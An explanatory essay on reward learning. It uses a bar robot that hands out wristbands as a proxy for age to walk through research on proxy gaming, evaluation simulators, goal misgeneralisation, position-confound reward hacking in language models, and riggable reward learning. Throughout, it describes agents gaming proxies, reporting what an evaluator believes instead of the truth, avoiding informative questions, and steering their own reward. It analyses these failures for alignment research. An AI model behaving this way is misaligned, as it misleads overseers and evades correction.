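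The form of the reward also matters. Under the conservation rule, giving out wristbands doesn't change the robot's belief on average, so it doesn't change the average of a reward that rises in a straight line with belief. Suppose the designers instead gave the robot a point whenever it was at least 66.8 percent sure that an attendee was an adult. With an adult-looking attendee, the robot starts out 66.7 percent sure and gets no point. If it gives the attendee a wristband, then 299 times in 300 no penalty follows, and the robot becomes 66.9 percent sure and gets the point. In the remaining case its belief drops to zero, so on average it is no surer than before. A correct belief would therefore not stop the robot from handing out wristbands to get this reward.

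In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Vanessa Kosoy considers what an agent must be able to find out when it does not know how its environment works. Her agents never perceive their reward directly, but they can estimate it by some experiment, though the experiment may have serious drawbacks. She imagines a machine that pulls levers to shape scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to check its progress, but doing so ruins the shape of the metal, so it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time and value paperclips it cannot see.

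At the bar, the corresponding experiment is the ID check, which loses the robot one point. Kosoy shows that learning can fail completely when no experiment is possible. In her example, two hypotheses about the world call for opposite actions, and no observation could tell them apart. The robot avoids this problem only because its designers told it the probabilities. If it had to learn for itself whether looking grown-up goes with being an adult, and nobody at the concert had an ID, no number of evenings at the bar would be enough.

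### Age, skill and health

Age is an unusually simple hidden variable because the robot can't change it. Many other markers stand for things that people can change, and often the designers want them to. *Strategic classification* is the study of how people respond when they know the rule someone will judge them by. *Strategic Classification* (2015) uses *gaming* to mean methods that give a person an unintended advantage without being dishonest or breaking the rules. The robot's conduct fits this description well because it is allowed to give out all its wristbands.

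*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) uses interventions to distinguish gaming from improvement. Suppose an employer judges applicants for programming jobs by their contributions to open-source software, and applicants find out and contribute more. If contributing makes people better programmers, their skill rises too. If contributions only reflect the skill people already have, contributing more leaves it unchanged. The employer sees the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases.

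The *improvement* from a rule is the average true quality after people have adapted to the rule, minus the average before. Miller and colleagues say that a rule encourages improvement if this difference is above zero, and gaming otherwise. When the marker is a wristband and the true quality is adulthood, the improvement is zero for every possible rule, so the robot can only game the marker.

To predict whether rewarding a marker of skill will improve the skill, an employer has to know both what causes what and how hard each change is for people. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which effort X raises quality Y, Y raises a test result Z, and the employer looks only at Z. Raising Z by itself does nothing for Y. But if changing X and Z together is easier than changing Z alone, people who want a better Z will also put in more effort, and Y will go up. They also prove that designing rules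 that encourage improvement is in general as hard as discovering the causal structure. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) notes that later methods deal with this difficulty by making assumptions about that structure.

The same distinction matters for a robot that looks after patients. Suppose a patient recovers with probability 0.5 without medicine and 0.8 with it, and the robot can also cool the thermometer. Giving the medicine raises the robot's expected belief in recovery from 0.5 to 0.8. This rise is correct, because the medicine makes recovery more likely. Cooling the thermometer leaves the expected belief at 0.5, provided the robot takes into account that it cooled it. A reward based on this belief would therefore give the robot a reason to give the medicine but not to cool the thermometer. Recovery is riggable here, and the designers need it to be. If they based the reward on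 an unriggable event instead, such as whether the patient would have recovered without treatment, the robot would have no reason to give the medicine.

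## How a learner comes to value the wristband

So far the designers have written the robot's reward by hand. Suppose the robot instead learns it from examples. At a training concert, staff check every ID at the entrance and give wristbands to all the adults and none of the minors. For each attendee, a labeller marks whether serving them a drink would be good (worth 1) or bad (worth −1). The robot receives each attendee's age and label, and whether they wore a wristband. It then stops learning and starts work at the bar, where it hands out the wristbands itself and sees an ID only if it asks for one.

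### Two rewards that fit every example

The robot considers two hypotheses about what makes a drink good. Either the customer must be an adult, as in the age reward, or the customer must have a wristband, as in the marker reward. The designers tell the robot about the deductions for penalties and ID requests, so it is unsure only about what makes a drink good. At the training concert, both hypotheses predict every label correctly.

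By Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies its odds between the two hypotheses by how much more probable a label is under one than under the other. Each label here is equally probable under both, so the multiplier is 1. If the robot starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of wristbands, it still has those odds after a million records. Its *prior*, the probabilities it held before it saw any data, therefore determines which hypothesis it favours. People find it obvious that a bar should care about age because they know about alcohol and the law, but a learner without that background has no reason to agree.

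The robot need not even think the wristband hypothesis likely. Let w be the probability it assigns to that hypothesis, and suppose it maximises the average of the two rewards, weighted by w and 1 − w. It gives wristbands and drinks to people who look adult whatever w is, since both rewards favour this. Now take 300 people who look young. If the robot gives them all wristbands, human checks remove two, with two penalties, and leave 100 adults and 198 minors. Serving these 298 people is worth 298 points under the marker reward and −98 under the age reward, so the total is

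> 298w − 98(1 − w) − 2 = 396w − 100

Withholding the wristbands is worth 0, so the robot gives everyone a wristband if w exceeds 100/396, or about 0.25. A robot that is three-quarters sure that age is what matters is roughly at this threshold.

### How many examples it takes

At real concerts, wristbands don't always match age, because an adult may lose one or a minor may borrow one. Suppose 1 attendee in 100 has such a mismatch, and the labeller always relies on the ID. The chance that a set of n records contains no mismatch is 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.37 for 100 records and 0.05 for 300. The designers need 459 records to bring it below 1 percent.

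A single separating case rules out the wristband hypothesis if the labeller never makes a mistake. If the labeller errs 2% of the time, the label is still 49 times as probable under the correct hypothesis as under the wristband hypothesis (0.98 against 0.02). Odds of 3 to 1 for wristbands then become 49 to 3 for adults, so w falls to 0.06 and the robot adopts the appearance policy.

A stronger prior takes more separating cases to overcome. If the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 in favor of wristbands, two separating cases lower w to 0.29, and the robot still gives everyone a wristband. A third lowers it below 0.01. If 1 record in 100 is a separating case, the designers would need about 300 records to expect three, and the other 297 would not help distinguish the hypotheses.

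### A labeller who looks at wrists

Suppose the labeller has no time to check IDs and judges by wristbands instead. The labels change only in the few separating cases, where an adult who has lost a wristband now gets the label "bad" and a minor with a borrowed one gets "good". Each of these labels favours the wristband hypothesis by 49 to 1. A robot that starts with even odds and sees three of them ends with odds of more than 100,000 to 1 for that hypothesis, and more records from the same labeller would only make it more certain.

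The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two ways for a system to end up with the wrong goal. In *goal misspecification*, developers or users give it an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. A robot that came to value wristbands under the careful labeller has misgeneralised. If it did so under the hurried labeller, the goal was misspecified, because the robot correctly learned what the labels reward.

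A more sophisticated learner could also consider the hypothesis that drinks for adults are good but the labeller judges age by the wristband. This fits the hurried labeller's records exactly as well as the wristband hypothesis does, so the learner's choice between them again depends on its prior. Allowing for the labeller's habits stops the data from counting against the age reward, but doesn't make the data count in its favour.

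### Asking the robot for its best guess

The robot may know things about an attendee that the labeller doesn't, for example because it has seen an ID. The designers could ask it whether the person is an adult and reward good answers. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced the general problem of how to train a system to report what it knows, including facts its developers cannot observe. They called this *eliciting latent knowledge*. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and prove limits on what feedback can achieve.

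Friedl and colleagues separate truthfulness from honesty. A truthful answer is correct, while an honest answer is the one most probable under the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who trusts linesmen with a 99 percent success rate is always honest but sometimes wrong. They prove that if an agent is capable enough and observes enough to work out the answer, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Rewarding correct answers would then reward honesty, provided somebody can tell which answers are correct.

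In the model, an *evaluator* forms its best guess from whatever it can observe. The agent scores 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives the answer the evaluator will believe is an *evaluation simulator*.

Under their Theorem 5.1, every fully capable agent is an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* during training. Mistakes are learnable if, in some training situation, the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about what the evaluator will think. The hurried labeller makes such mistakes. If the robot has seen the ID of a minor with a borrowed wristband, it scores 0 for answering "minor" and 1 for answering "adult", so the highest-scoring policy is to report the wristband. Random slips don't have this effect, because the robot cannot predict them. If an evaluator who reads IDs presses the wrong button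 2 percent of the time, the truth is still the robot's best answer.

### When the feedback is perfect

One might hope that a flawless evaluator would solve the problem. Theorem 5.2 removes the guarantee even then, and its proof rests on an idea that applies to any learned goal. Friedl and colleagues describe a training environment by a set of *distributions*, which are the different settings of its chances, such as the share of minors in the crowd or the way staff issue wristbands. The environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between two rewards U and Ũ if, for every training distribution σ,

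> the optimal policies for U under σ = the optimal policies for Ũ under σ

At the training concert, serving exactly the people with wristbands is best under both the age reward and the marker reward. Training there is therefore ambiguous between the two rewards, even if they give different scores.

The proof then considers an agent that is optimal for Ũ in every situation. Because of the ambiguity, the agent is also optimal for U throughout training, so testing its behaviour there cannot reveal a problem. If U and Ũ diverge somewhere outside training, the agent performs badly according to U as soon as it reaches such a situation. In Theorem 5.2, U rewards the true answer and Ũ rewards the evaluator's answer. The two agree during training because the evaluator makes no mistakes there. If the evaluator would make mistakes outside training, training may produce an evaluation simulator.

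The word "may" depends on the assumption that training is *indifferent* between equally capable agents. Friedl and colleagues call training indifferent when, for all the developers know, the algorithm might return either agent. The conclusion then follows easily, since a process that might return any agent with a perfect record might return a bad one. The theorem's main claim is that a bad agent with a perfect record always exists. It gives no probability of getting that agent, and it does not cover developers who know that their method favours honesty or who can examine the agent's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

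Some of the other assumptions make the designers' task easier. The agent and its developers share one list of variables, so "adult" means the same thing to both. A "capable" agent is one that is optimal under every training distribution, which no real system is.

Theorem 5.1 also requires an *unmediated* decision, one that affects the reward directly and changes nothing else that the reward depends on. The robot breaks this condition when it hands out wristbands that an evaluator will later look at. Matching the evaluator would still score best, but the proof uses the condition to show that the agent has an accurate model of the world and is therefore answering against its own beliefs. The proof of Theorem 5.2 does not use the condition, because it only has to show that one well-informed agent with the wrong goal exists.

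### A good model of the world leaves the goal open

A robot that understood the concert better might seem less likely to value wristbands, because it would know that wristbands depend on age and that giving someone a wristband doesn't change their age. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt have proved that if an agent acts nearly optimally under a wide enough range of changes to its environment, its behaviour determines an approximately correct causal model of that environment. Their theorem appears to support this idea.

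Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates the proof with an agent that chooses between two treatments. A hidden variable decides which treatment is effective. An experimenter sets this variable to 1 with probability α, tells the agent α, and raises it until the agent switches treatments. At the switching point, the two treatments must have equal expected value for the agent. If the experimenter knows how much the agent values a cure, they can use this equality to infer how effective the agent believes each treatment to be.

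The method depends on knowing the agent's reward in advance. As Levine notes, behaviour alone is not enough to recover both the goal and the model without further assumptions, because many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. In the bar example, a robot with the marker reward and correct beliefs gives everyone a wristband, and so does a robot with the age reward that wrongly believes its own wristbands turn people into adults. Someone watching at the entrance could not tell the two robots apart. Better information about wristbands would correct the second robot's mistake but would not affect the first robot.

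A robot can use a causal model to predict what will happen if it puts a wristband on someone. But the model doesn't include a score for the outcome, so two robots with identical, perfectly accurate models can score every drink served to a minor differently.

### Means mistaken for ends

In the training records, a wristband merely accompanied adulthood. Learners also meet features that people bring about because they lead to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health.

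An environment with three states shows how much damage this confusion can do. In the common state, the agent earns 0 per step. From there it can try to reach an intermediate state, and succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. In the intermediate state it earns −1 per step. It can stay there or move on to the goal, where it earns a large reward M before returning to the common state. People want the agent to keep moving toward the goal.

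Let M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves spends most of its time in the common state and receives an average reward of about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the agent 1 for being in the intermediate state, because people chose to go there. Staying put then yields 1 per step on the learned reward, slightly more than moving does. The agent settles in the intermediate state, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. The learned reward was off by only 2 points, in a problem where the goal is worth 100. Marklund and colleagues prove that for a large enough M and a small enough ε, even a slight error of this kind always has this effect.

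They also show that a common learning method produces the error. The method learns from people's comparisons of two short stretches of behaviour, and assumes they prefer the one with more reward. Suppose people also look ahead and count what the final state is likely to lead to, which is its *value*. If both stretches start in the same state and last one step, the starting rewards cancel, and the comparison depends only on the values of the two end states. With unlimited data of this kind, the learned reward equals the value function up to a constant. With longer stretches, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

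Trained agents provide some evidence of this. Marklund and colleagues point to a 2018 study in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, collecting learned reward for a place that people valued because it led to the key.

At the concert, a robot might learn by watching staff choose to give wristbands to adults whose IDs they have checked, so that those adults can buy drinks later. A robot that ignored this purpose would treat an attendee having a wristband as good in itself, even before anyone had served a drink. It could then get its reward at the entrance, whereas the marker reward is given only at the bar. If it could also take wristbands back, it could get more reward by handing them out again.

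Marklund and colleagues prove the severe result only for their three-state environment, and they expect their exact definition of the confusion to be too strict for real settings. The result also requires an environment where the true goal is hard to revisit and the means is easy to repeat and unrewarding in itself.

### What trained systems pick up

A well-known case of goal misgeneralisation comes from the video game CoinRun. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In training, the coin and the location had earned exactly the same reward, just as the adult and the wristband had.

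Theorem 5.2 leaves the choice between such goals open. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a pattern in this choice. They trained 108 agents to find an object in a maze. If the object was a red cross, for example, an agent could learn to pursue it for its colour or its shape. Some agents trained on one object, and others trained on one and then another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

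The agents' choices were fairly consistent. When the researchers scored each object using some of the pairs, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses attracted agents most strongly, and black attracted them least. Among the goals that fitted, training therefore favoured those based on features that this kind of network picks up easily. This is a problem for the designers at the bar, because a wristband is easy to see and age is not.

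The order of training also mattered. If both stages shared a feature, such as the colour red, the agents valued that feature more, and they valued the second object's new feature much less than they would have without the shared one. If designers trained the robot on wristbands first and then added age records while the wristbands were still correct, it might learn little about age. However, the mazes are a toy setting, and the result may not carry over to a robot that reads IDs.

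Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a close equivalent of the training concert for language models. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option questions and trained ten models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on 1,266 of them. In this training, the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was accurate, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled, and compared them with models that had trained on shuffled options.

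| Model and training | Correct answers | Chose option A |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shuffled | 67% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, always A | 26% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, shuffled | 82% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, always A | 31% | 94% |

Guessing among four options gives 25 percent accuracy. Other models, including the larger Qwen2.5 models, avoided the shortcut despite perfect confounding. Size alone did not explain the difference, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy collapsed.

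Some models still did the mathematics. In one question about the prices of juice boxes, a model correctly worked out a difference of 2 dollars, which was option D, but answered A. A judge model found correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer in 66 percent of the test questions for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 6 percent after shuffled training. A stricter check, which only compared numbers, gave 19 percent and 0 percent. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but both measures show that the model could work out the right answer and still choose by position. This is similar to a robot that knows a customer is a minor but serves them because of the wristband.

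The habit also spread to other subjects, such as biology and logic. On 50 questions from these fields and others, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A between 72 and 80 percent of the time, up from between 24 and 32 percent. In a question about careers, it chose killing people for money in 84 percent of samples when that was option A and in none when it was option B. These are small tests. Mishra and colleagues also used a single, deliberately strong confound, so a weaker one might have less effect.

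Similar correlations occur in ordinary training data. For example, a model that scores answers, called a *reward model*, may learn to reward length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the factors such a model finds in an answer into those that affect the answer's true quality and those that do not, such as length and style. A standard reward model can use both kinds to score an answer.

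### Collecting cases that separate the two

Since ordinary records provide so little evidence, the designers could create informative ones by asking ten adults to take off their wristbands and ten minors to put them on, then having the labeller check all twenty IDs. With a random error rate of 2 percent, these twenty records would overcome almost any prior, with far less effort than collecting 2,000 ordinary records.

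Ties can serve the same purpose when people judge options in pairs. If a labeller says it is equally good to give a drink to an adult with a wristband and to an adult without one, the wristband cannot be what matters. Moya and colleagues studied a method for training language models directly on preferences. They found that it relied on irrelevant features because the data favoured those features on average and because the features correlated with real quality. Training on ties reduced this reliance overall. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) builds on this finding by adding a way to choose the most useful ties when the training budget is limited.

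Cases where the marker and the hidden variable differ work best if the learner sees them early. Mishra and colleagues took models that had learned to choose A and trained them for another 200 steps with shuffled options, so that the correct answer was not A in about three questions in four. An ideal Bayesian learner would have dropped the shortcut at once. Several models recovered on the mathematics questions, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84 percent of the time in other subjects. In the careers question, the same model still chose killing in 70 percent of samples when it was option A. Designers who tested only the original task could have concluded too soon that a model had recovered.

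The designers also have to think of the right feature to separate. If everyone who helped with the staged records wore a concert T-shirt, the learner could not learn anything about T-shirts from those records.

### Making the reward ignore the wristband

Another approach builds the distinction into training. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* requires *causal invariance*, which means that changing features that do not affect true quality should not change the reward. At the bar, the designers could require that putting on or removing a wristband does not change the reward for a drink, as long as the customer's age stays the same. Only the age reward meets this requirement, even if the marker reward also fits every training record.

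The requirement works because the designers have told the learner which feature is irrelevant, which it could not have learned from the records. Designers who believed that wristbands were what mattered could require invariance to age instead, and the same method would produce the marker reward.

They also have to apply the condition in the right place. Once age is fixed, the reward should not depend on the wristband, but the robot's estimate of age sometimes should. At a concert where staff check every ID, a wristband identifies adults perfectly. A robot that had to ignore it would judge age by appearance and be wrong a third of the time.

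### Keeping every hypothesis that fits

The robot could also put off choosing between the two rewards until it has to. Armstrong works on an approach of this kind, which he calls *concept extrapolation*, and describes it in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. In one of his examples, which resembles the bar, an AI learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". Later it gains the ability to change the text and produces pictures of unsmiling people labelled "happy". Armstrong wants the AI to notice then that the face and the word no longer match, and to generate several possible meanings of its reward.

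Any set of labeled examples fits many candidate features. Armstrong illustrates this with labeled images of one handwritten digit above another, where the two always match. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom one, but every curve in either digit would also predict the label. Unlabeled images can narrow the list. If the AI sees many with a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits can differ, and can concentrate on those two candidates. At the concert, the robot can notice that an ID and a wristband disagree without a label, and needs one only to learn which of them counts.

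The benefit of asking is easy to calculate. Suppose the robot at the bar assigns probability 1/2 to each reward. If it does not ask, it gives everyone a wristband. For a crowd of 600, this is worth 594 points under the marker reward and 0 under the age reward, or 297 on average. If it asks and gets the right answer, it either earns the 594 or switches to the appearance policy and earns 100 on the age reward, an average of 347. One question is therefore worth 50 points. In general, when w is above the threshold of about 0.25, asking is worth

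> 100 × (1 − w)

points. After the hurried labeller's three separating cases, this comes to less than a thousandth of a point, and the robot would not ask if the question carried any cost at all. Asking helps only while the robot is still in doubt, and misleading labels remove the doubt.

Instead of asking which reward is right, the robot could choose the policy with the best worst-case score. The appearance policy would score 298 on the wristband reward and 100 on the age reward, while giving everyone wristbands would score 594 and 0. The robot would choose the appearance policy, and no other policy has a better worst case because none can earn more than 100 on the age reward. But this method only works with a sensible list of hypotheses. If the robot also had to guard against the possibility that drinks are good only for people without wristbands, it could do no better than serve nobody.

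Armstrong believes that an AI with a good model of the world, shown videos of happy people, would find "actual happy humans" among the simpler explanations of its reward, though "videos of happy people" will always fit the data better. He told AXRP that he has not proved this. He also says that it is easy to construct cases where the method fails, mainly because there are too many candidate explanations and choosing the wrong one does too much damage. Asking a question helps the robot at the bar only if the person bases the answer on age and nothing the robot does beforehand can change that answer.

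## When the agent can steer what it learns

Suppose the robot has to learn during the concert what makes a drink good, by asking the staff between handing out wristbands and serving drinks. It then chooses whether, when and whom to ask the same way it makes any other choice, by expected reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents in this position. Learning is *online* when the agent learns its reward function while pursuing it.

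### A child asks for career advice

The paper's running example is a child who wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, gets a definite answer and adopts it permanently. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so the child will score 10 if it ends up with the banker reward and 1 with the doctor reward.

A *reward-function learning process* is a rule that gives each candidate reward function R a probability P(R | h), where h is a complete history. The child's rule gives probability 1 to whichever reward the chosen parent names. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest value, scoring each history by the reward functions it has learned in that history:

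> value of a policy = Σₕ P(h | policy) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R(h)

Whether the child is really learning anything depends on what it believes about its parents. Suppose they always agree, though the child doesn't know on which career. Asking either parent then reveals a fact that was settled beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *uninfluenceable*. Formally, a fixed rule P(R | μ) links each possible environment μ to reward functions, and the agent only has to find out which environment it is in:

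> P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Now suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor". It can choose its reward function by choosing which parent to ask. The process is *riggable*, because the reward function the child can expect to end up with depends on its policy.

Finally, suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. Whichever parent the child asks, it expects an even mixture of the two rewards, so the process is *unriggable*. But it is not uninfluenceable. In the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes certain of the banker reward if it asks the mother and of the doctor reward if it asks the father, so no fixed rule linking environments to rewards can match both outcomes.

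Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because its reward depends only on the environment. No policy changes the agent's average later belief about the environment, by the conservation of expected evidence.

### Looking at a coin and setting it

The post that introduced the paper, *learning and manipulating learning*, compares two things an agent can do with a coin that determines its reward. If the agent looks at the coin, it becomes certain of its reward, but before looking it considers heads and tails equally likely. If it turns the coin to heads, it also becomes certain, but because it has chosen the answer itself.

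At the venue, asking for ID is like looking at the coin, and giving out a wristband is like setting it. Each attendee has two candidate rewards. One values a drink at 1, which is right for an adult, and the other values it at −1, which is right for a minor. The learning process is uninfluenceable if the robot chooses between them using its belief about the attendee's age (the age reward), but riggable if it uses whether the attendee is wearing a wristband (the marker reward).

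The agent can also act first and settle the reward afterwards, because the learning process takes the whole history as its input. In an earlier post by Armstrong, *reward function learning the learning process*, a robot can set a lever that determines whether it is rewarded for cooking or washing. Its best plan is to cook two pizzas and then push the lever to "cooking", which only makes the cooking it has already done count towards its reward. If the designers scored the drinks at closing time, a robot behind the bar could likewise serve everyone first and put wristbands on them at the exit.

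### Giving up reward with certainty

A riggable process can make an agent do something that is worse under every reward it might learn. The child in the earlier example knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". Armstrong and colleagues point out that the child will still ask its mother even if it loses 1 point for doing so under either reward. Asking her teaches it the banker reward and gives it 10 − 1 = 9 points, while asking its father teaches it the doctor reward and gives it 1. But under either reward alone, asking its father would give it 1 point more than asking its mother (10 rather than 9 under the banker reward, and 1 rather than 0 under the doctor reward).

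An equivalent case at the door has no human checks, and each wristband the robot gives out lowers its score by 0.1 points. The robot gives an attendee a wristband, serves the drink and counts 0.9 points. Serving the drink without the wristband would have been 0.1 points better whether the attendee is an adult (1 against 0.9) or a minor (−1 against −1.1). The robot gives out the wristband anyway because the wristband determines whether the reward for adults or for minors applies.

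Armstrong and colleagues prove that, in an unriggable process, an agent that maximises value never picks policy B if policy A is sure to beat it under every candidate reward. For each candidate, pick a dividing score that A always exceeds and B never reaches. Because the process is unriggable, both policies lead, on average, to the same mixture of rewards, and therefore to the same average dividing score. A's value is above that average and B's is below it.

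They also prove that every riggable process is one *relabelling* away from the sacrifice. A relabelling keeps the learning rule but changes what the candidate rewards pay for. If the process is riggable, then at some point two actions, a and b, lead to different expected rewards. Relabel the candidates so that the two expected rewards pay as follows:

| | Pays for a | Pays for b |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward after a | 1 | 2 |
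| Expected reward after b | −1 | 0 |

If the agent takes a, the top row scores it and it gets 1; if it takes b, the bottom row scores it and it gets 0. It therefore takes a, although both rows give one point more for b. The theorem means that nothing in the learning rule itself prevents this waste of reward, not that every agent with a riggable process wastes reward. An agent's good behaviour therefore depends on what its candidate rewards happen to give points for.

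### Three failures in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues turned the parents example into a grid of twelve squares. The agent starts with money one square to the north, a stethoscope one square to the south, its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. Reaching the money is worth 10 under the banker reward, and reaching the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor reward. The agent loses 0.1 each turn. It gives each reward a weight of one half until it visits a parent, and then it adopts the answer of the first parent it visits.

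The researchers counted the mother's answer as correct. They compared this standard agent with one whose reward is whatever the mother would say if asked, which makes its learning process uninfluenceable. Both agents used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how good each action is in each situation. The researchers ran each set-up 1,000 times, and the table gives the values of the best policies the agents learned.

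| What the parents say | What the standard agent does | Its own score | Its true score | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, each answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, each answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

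In the first row, the standard agent can already predict what its mother will say, but its rule counts only answers it has heard, so it takes four extra turns to get one. A robot at the door wastes effort in the same way if it has run out of wristbands but knows from an attendee's ID that they are an adult. It walks to the storeroom for another wristband before it serves the drink, because its reward depends on the wristband.

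The second row is more serious. The agent can predict that either parent will say "doctor", and it gains by not hearing the answer. With half its weight still on the banker reward, it values the money at 5. The true reward gives nothing for the money, so the agent only loses a turn.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) had described the same refusal in an agent unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people, an example based on a comedy sketch by Eddie Izzard. The agent can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it knows that if it asks, people will tell it to bake. Asking is worth 1 to it, while staying in doubt and causing three deaths is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

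In the earlier example with a crowd of 600, suppose the robot keeps even odds between the marker reward and the age reward until the manager answers, and can predict that the manager will say "adults". If it asks, it can earn at most 100 points. If it doesn't ask, it gives everyone a wristband and counts that as 297 points, while earning 0 on the age reward. By its own count, asking would lose it 197 points, although the same question was worth 50 points to a robot that could not predict the answer. A correct Bayesian would have moved to the age reward as soon as it could predict the answer, so it would have had no reason to avoid asking.

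Rules that sound careful can have the same flaw. In *learning and manipulating learning*, an AI faces two guards, one of whom always lies, and adopts a guard's answer once it is 99 percent sure that this guard is truthful. If it is 98 percent sure and expects an answer that would be hard to satisfy, it does better to stop investigating. A more powerful AI could instead take control of the guard and force him to give the answer it prefers.

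In the third row, the process is unriggable. The agent asks its father because the round trip to him is two turns shorter. When the parents disagree, which happens half the time, it goes after the wrong object and scores −0.3, which lowers its average from 5.2 to 2.45. If it had gone straight for the money without asking anyone, it would have averaged 4.9, so asking halved its true score.

Something similar happens if a steward stands next to the robot and the manager, whose answer should count, is across the hall. Suppose each is equally likely to say "adults" or "wristbands", independently of the other. A robot that asks the manager averages 347 points, before subtracting points for the walk. A robot that asks the steward gets 347 when the two agree and 149 when they disagree, for an average of 248. That is less than the 297 it would average by asking nobody and giving everyone a wristband.

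The results of these experiments are mostly unsurprising, since anyone can work out the best policies on twelve squares by counting turns. But they show that an ordinary learning algorithm finds the evasive policies without any built-in idea of manipulating a parent. The agents also had the right probabilities for what each parent would say, so better information about the parents would not have stopped the evasion.

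### When the average stays the same

In an unriggable learning process, the agent can't change the average of what it learns, but it can still reverse what it learns in each case. In the chess example of Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards, but not the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The process is unriggable because the probability that the agent ends up rewarded for a white victory is 1/2 whether or not it swaps. The agent chooses to swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

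The same reversal can happen at the door. Suppose staff check every ID and put wristbands on adults, but the robot can change their instructions beforehand so that the wristbands go to minors. Half the attendees are adults, so the next one will wear a wristband with probability 1/2 under either instruction. If adults order one drink each and minors order two, the robot expects 0.5 points from the next attendee under the original instructions and 1 point after the change, so it changes the instructions.

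The process at the door is unriggable only until the robot sees who is next. Once it sees someone who looks adult, the probability of a wristband is 2/3 under the original instructions and 1/3 under the changed ones. *reward function learning the learning process* makes the same point about a robot that can ask either an adult or an infant who answers at random. That process is unriggable if the robot can predict neither answer, but becomes riggable if the robot learns what the adult will say. A designer testing for rigging would have to know exactly what the agent knows.

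Armstrong had proposed a stronger condition in 2015. He first required that no action change the average probability of any candidate reward, and called this "conservation of expected ethics". He then found that an agent could still gain by not hearing that the right goal is whichever one is harder to achieve, so he also required the average to stay the same given any further fact. This rules out the chess swap, since given heads, the probability of being rewarded for white is 1 without the swap and 0 with it. It also rules out choosing between parents who disagree. But Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that satisfies the condition, and he thought it might be too strong to be useful.

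### Facts about the environment

An uninfluenceable process meets this stronger condition if the further facts are about the environment, because the environment alone fixes the reward. An unriggable process is easier to check for, so it would be useful if designers could get from one to an uninfluenceable process. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same expected reward function after every history.

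For the child with two independent parents, the substitute process links the environments to these rewards:

> Both would say "banker": 3/2 × banker reward − 1/2 × doctor reward
>
> Both would say "doctor": 3/2 × doctor reward − 1/2 × banker reward
>
> They would disagree: 1/2 × banker reward + 1/2 × doctor reward

If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the average of the first and third lines should equal the banker reward, and it does.

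The general proof starts from the average reward before anything has happened. It then adds the shift that each answer the agent could get in an environment would cause, including answers to questions the agent never asks. In an unriggable process, the shifts that can follow any one question average to zero, so the shifts from unasked questions cancel, leaving only those from questions the agent asks.

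In some cases, the construction requires environments that could not exist. For example, suppose the parents write down their answers in advance and the child sees both after choosing a parent. The construction then adds twelve environments in which the child's choice changes what is already on the paper.

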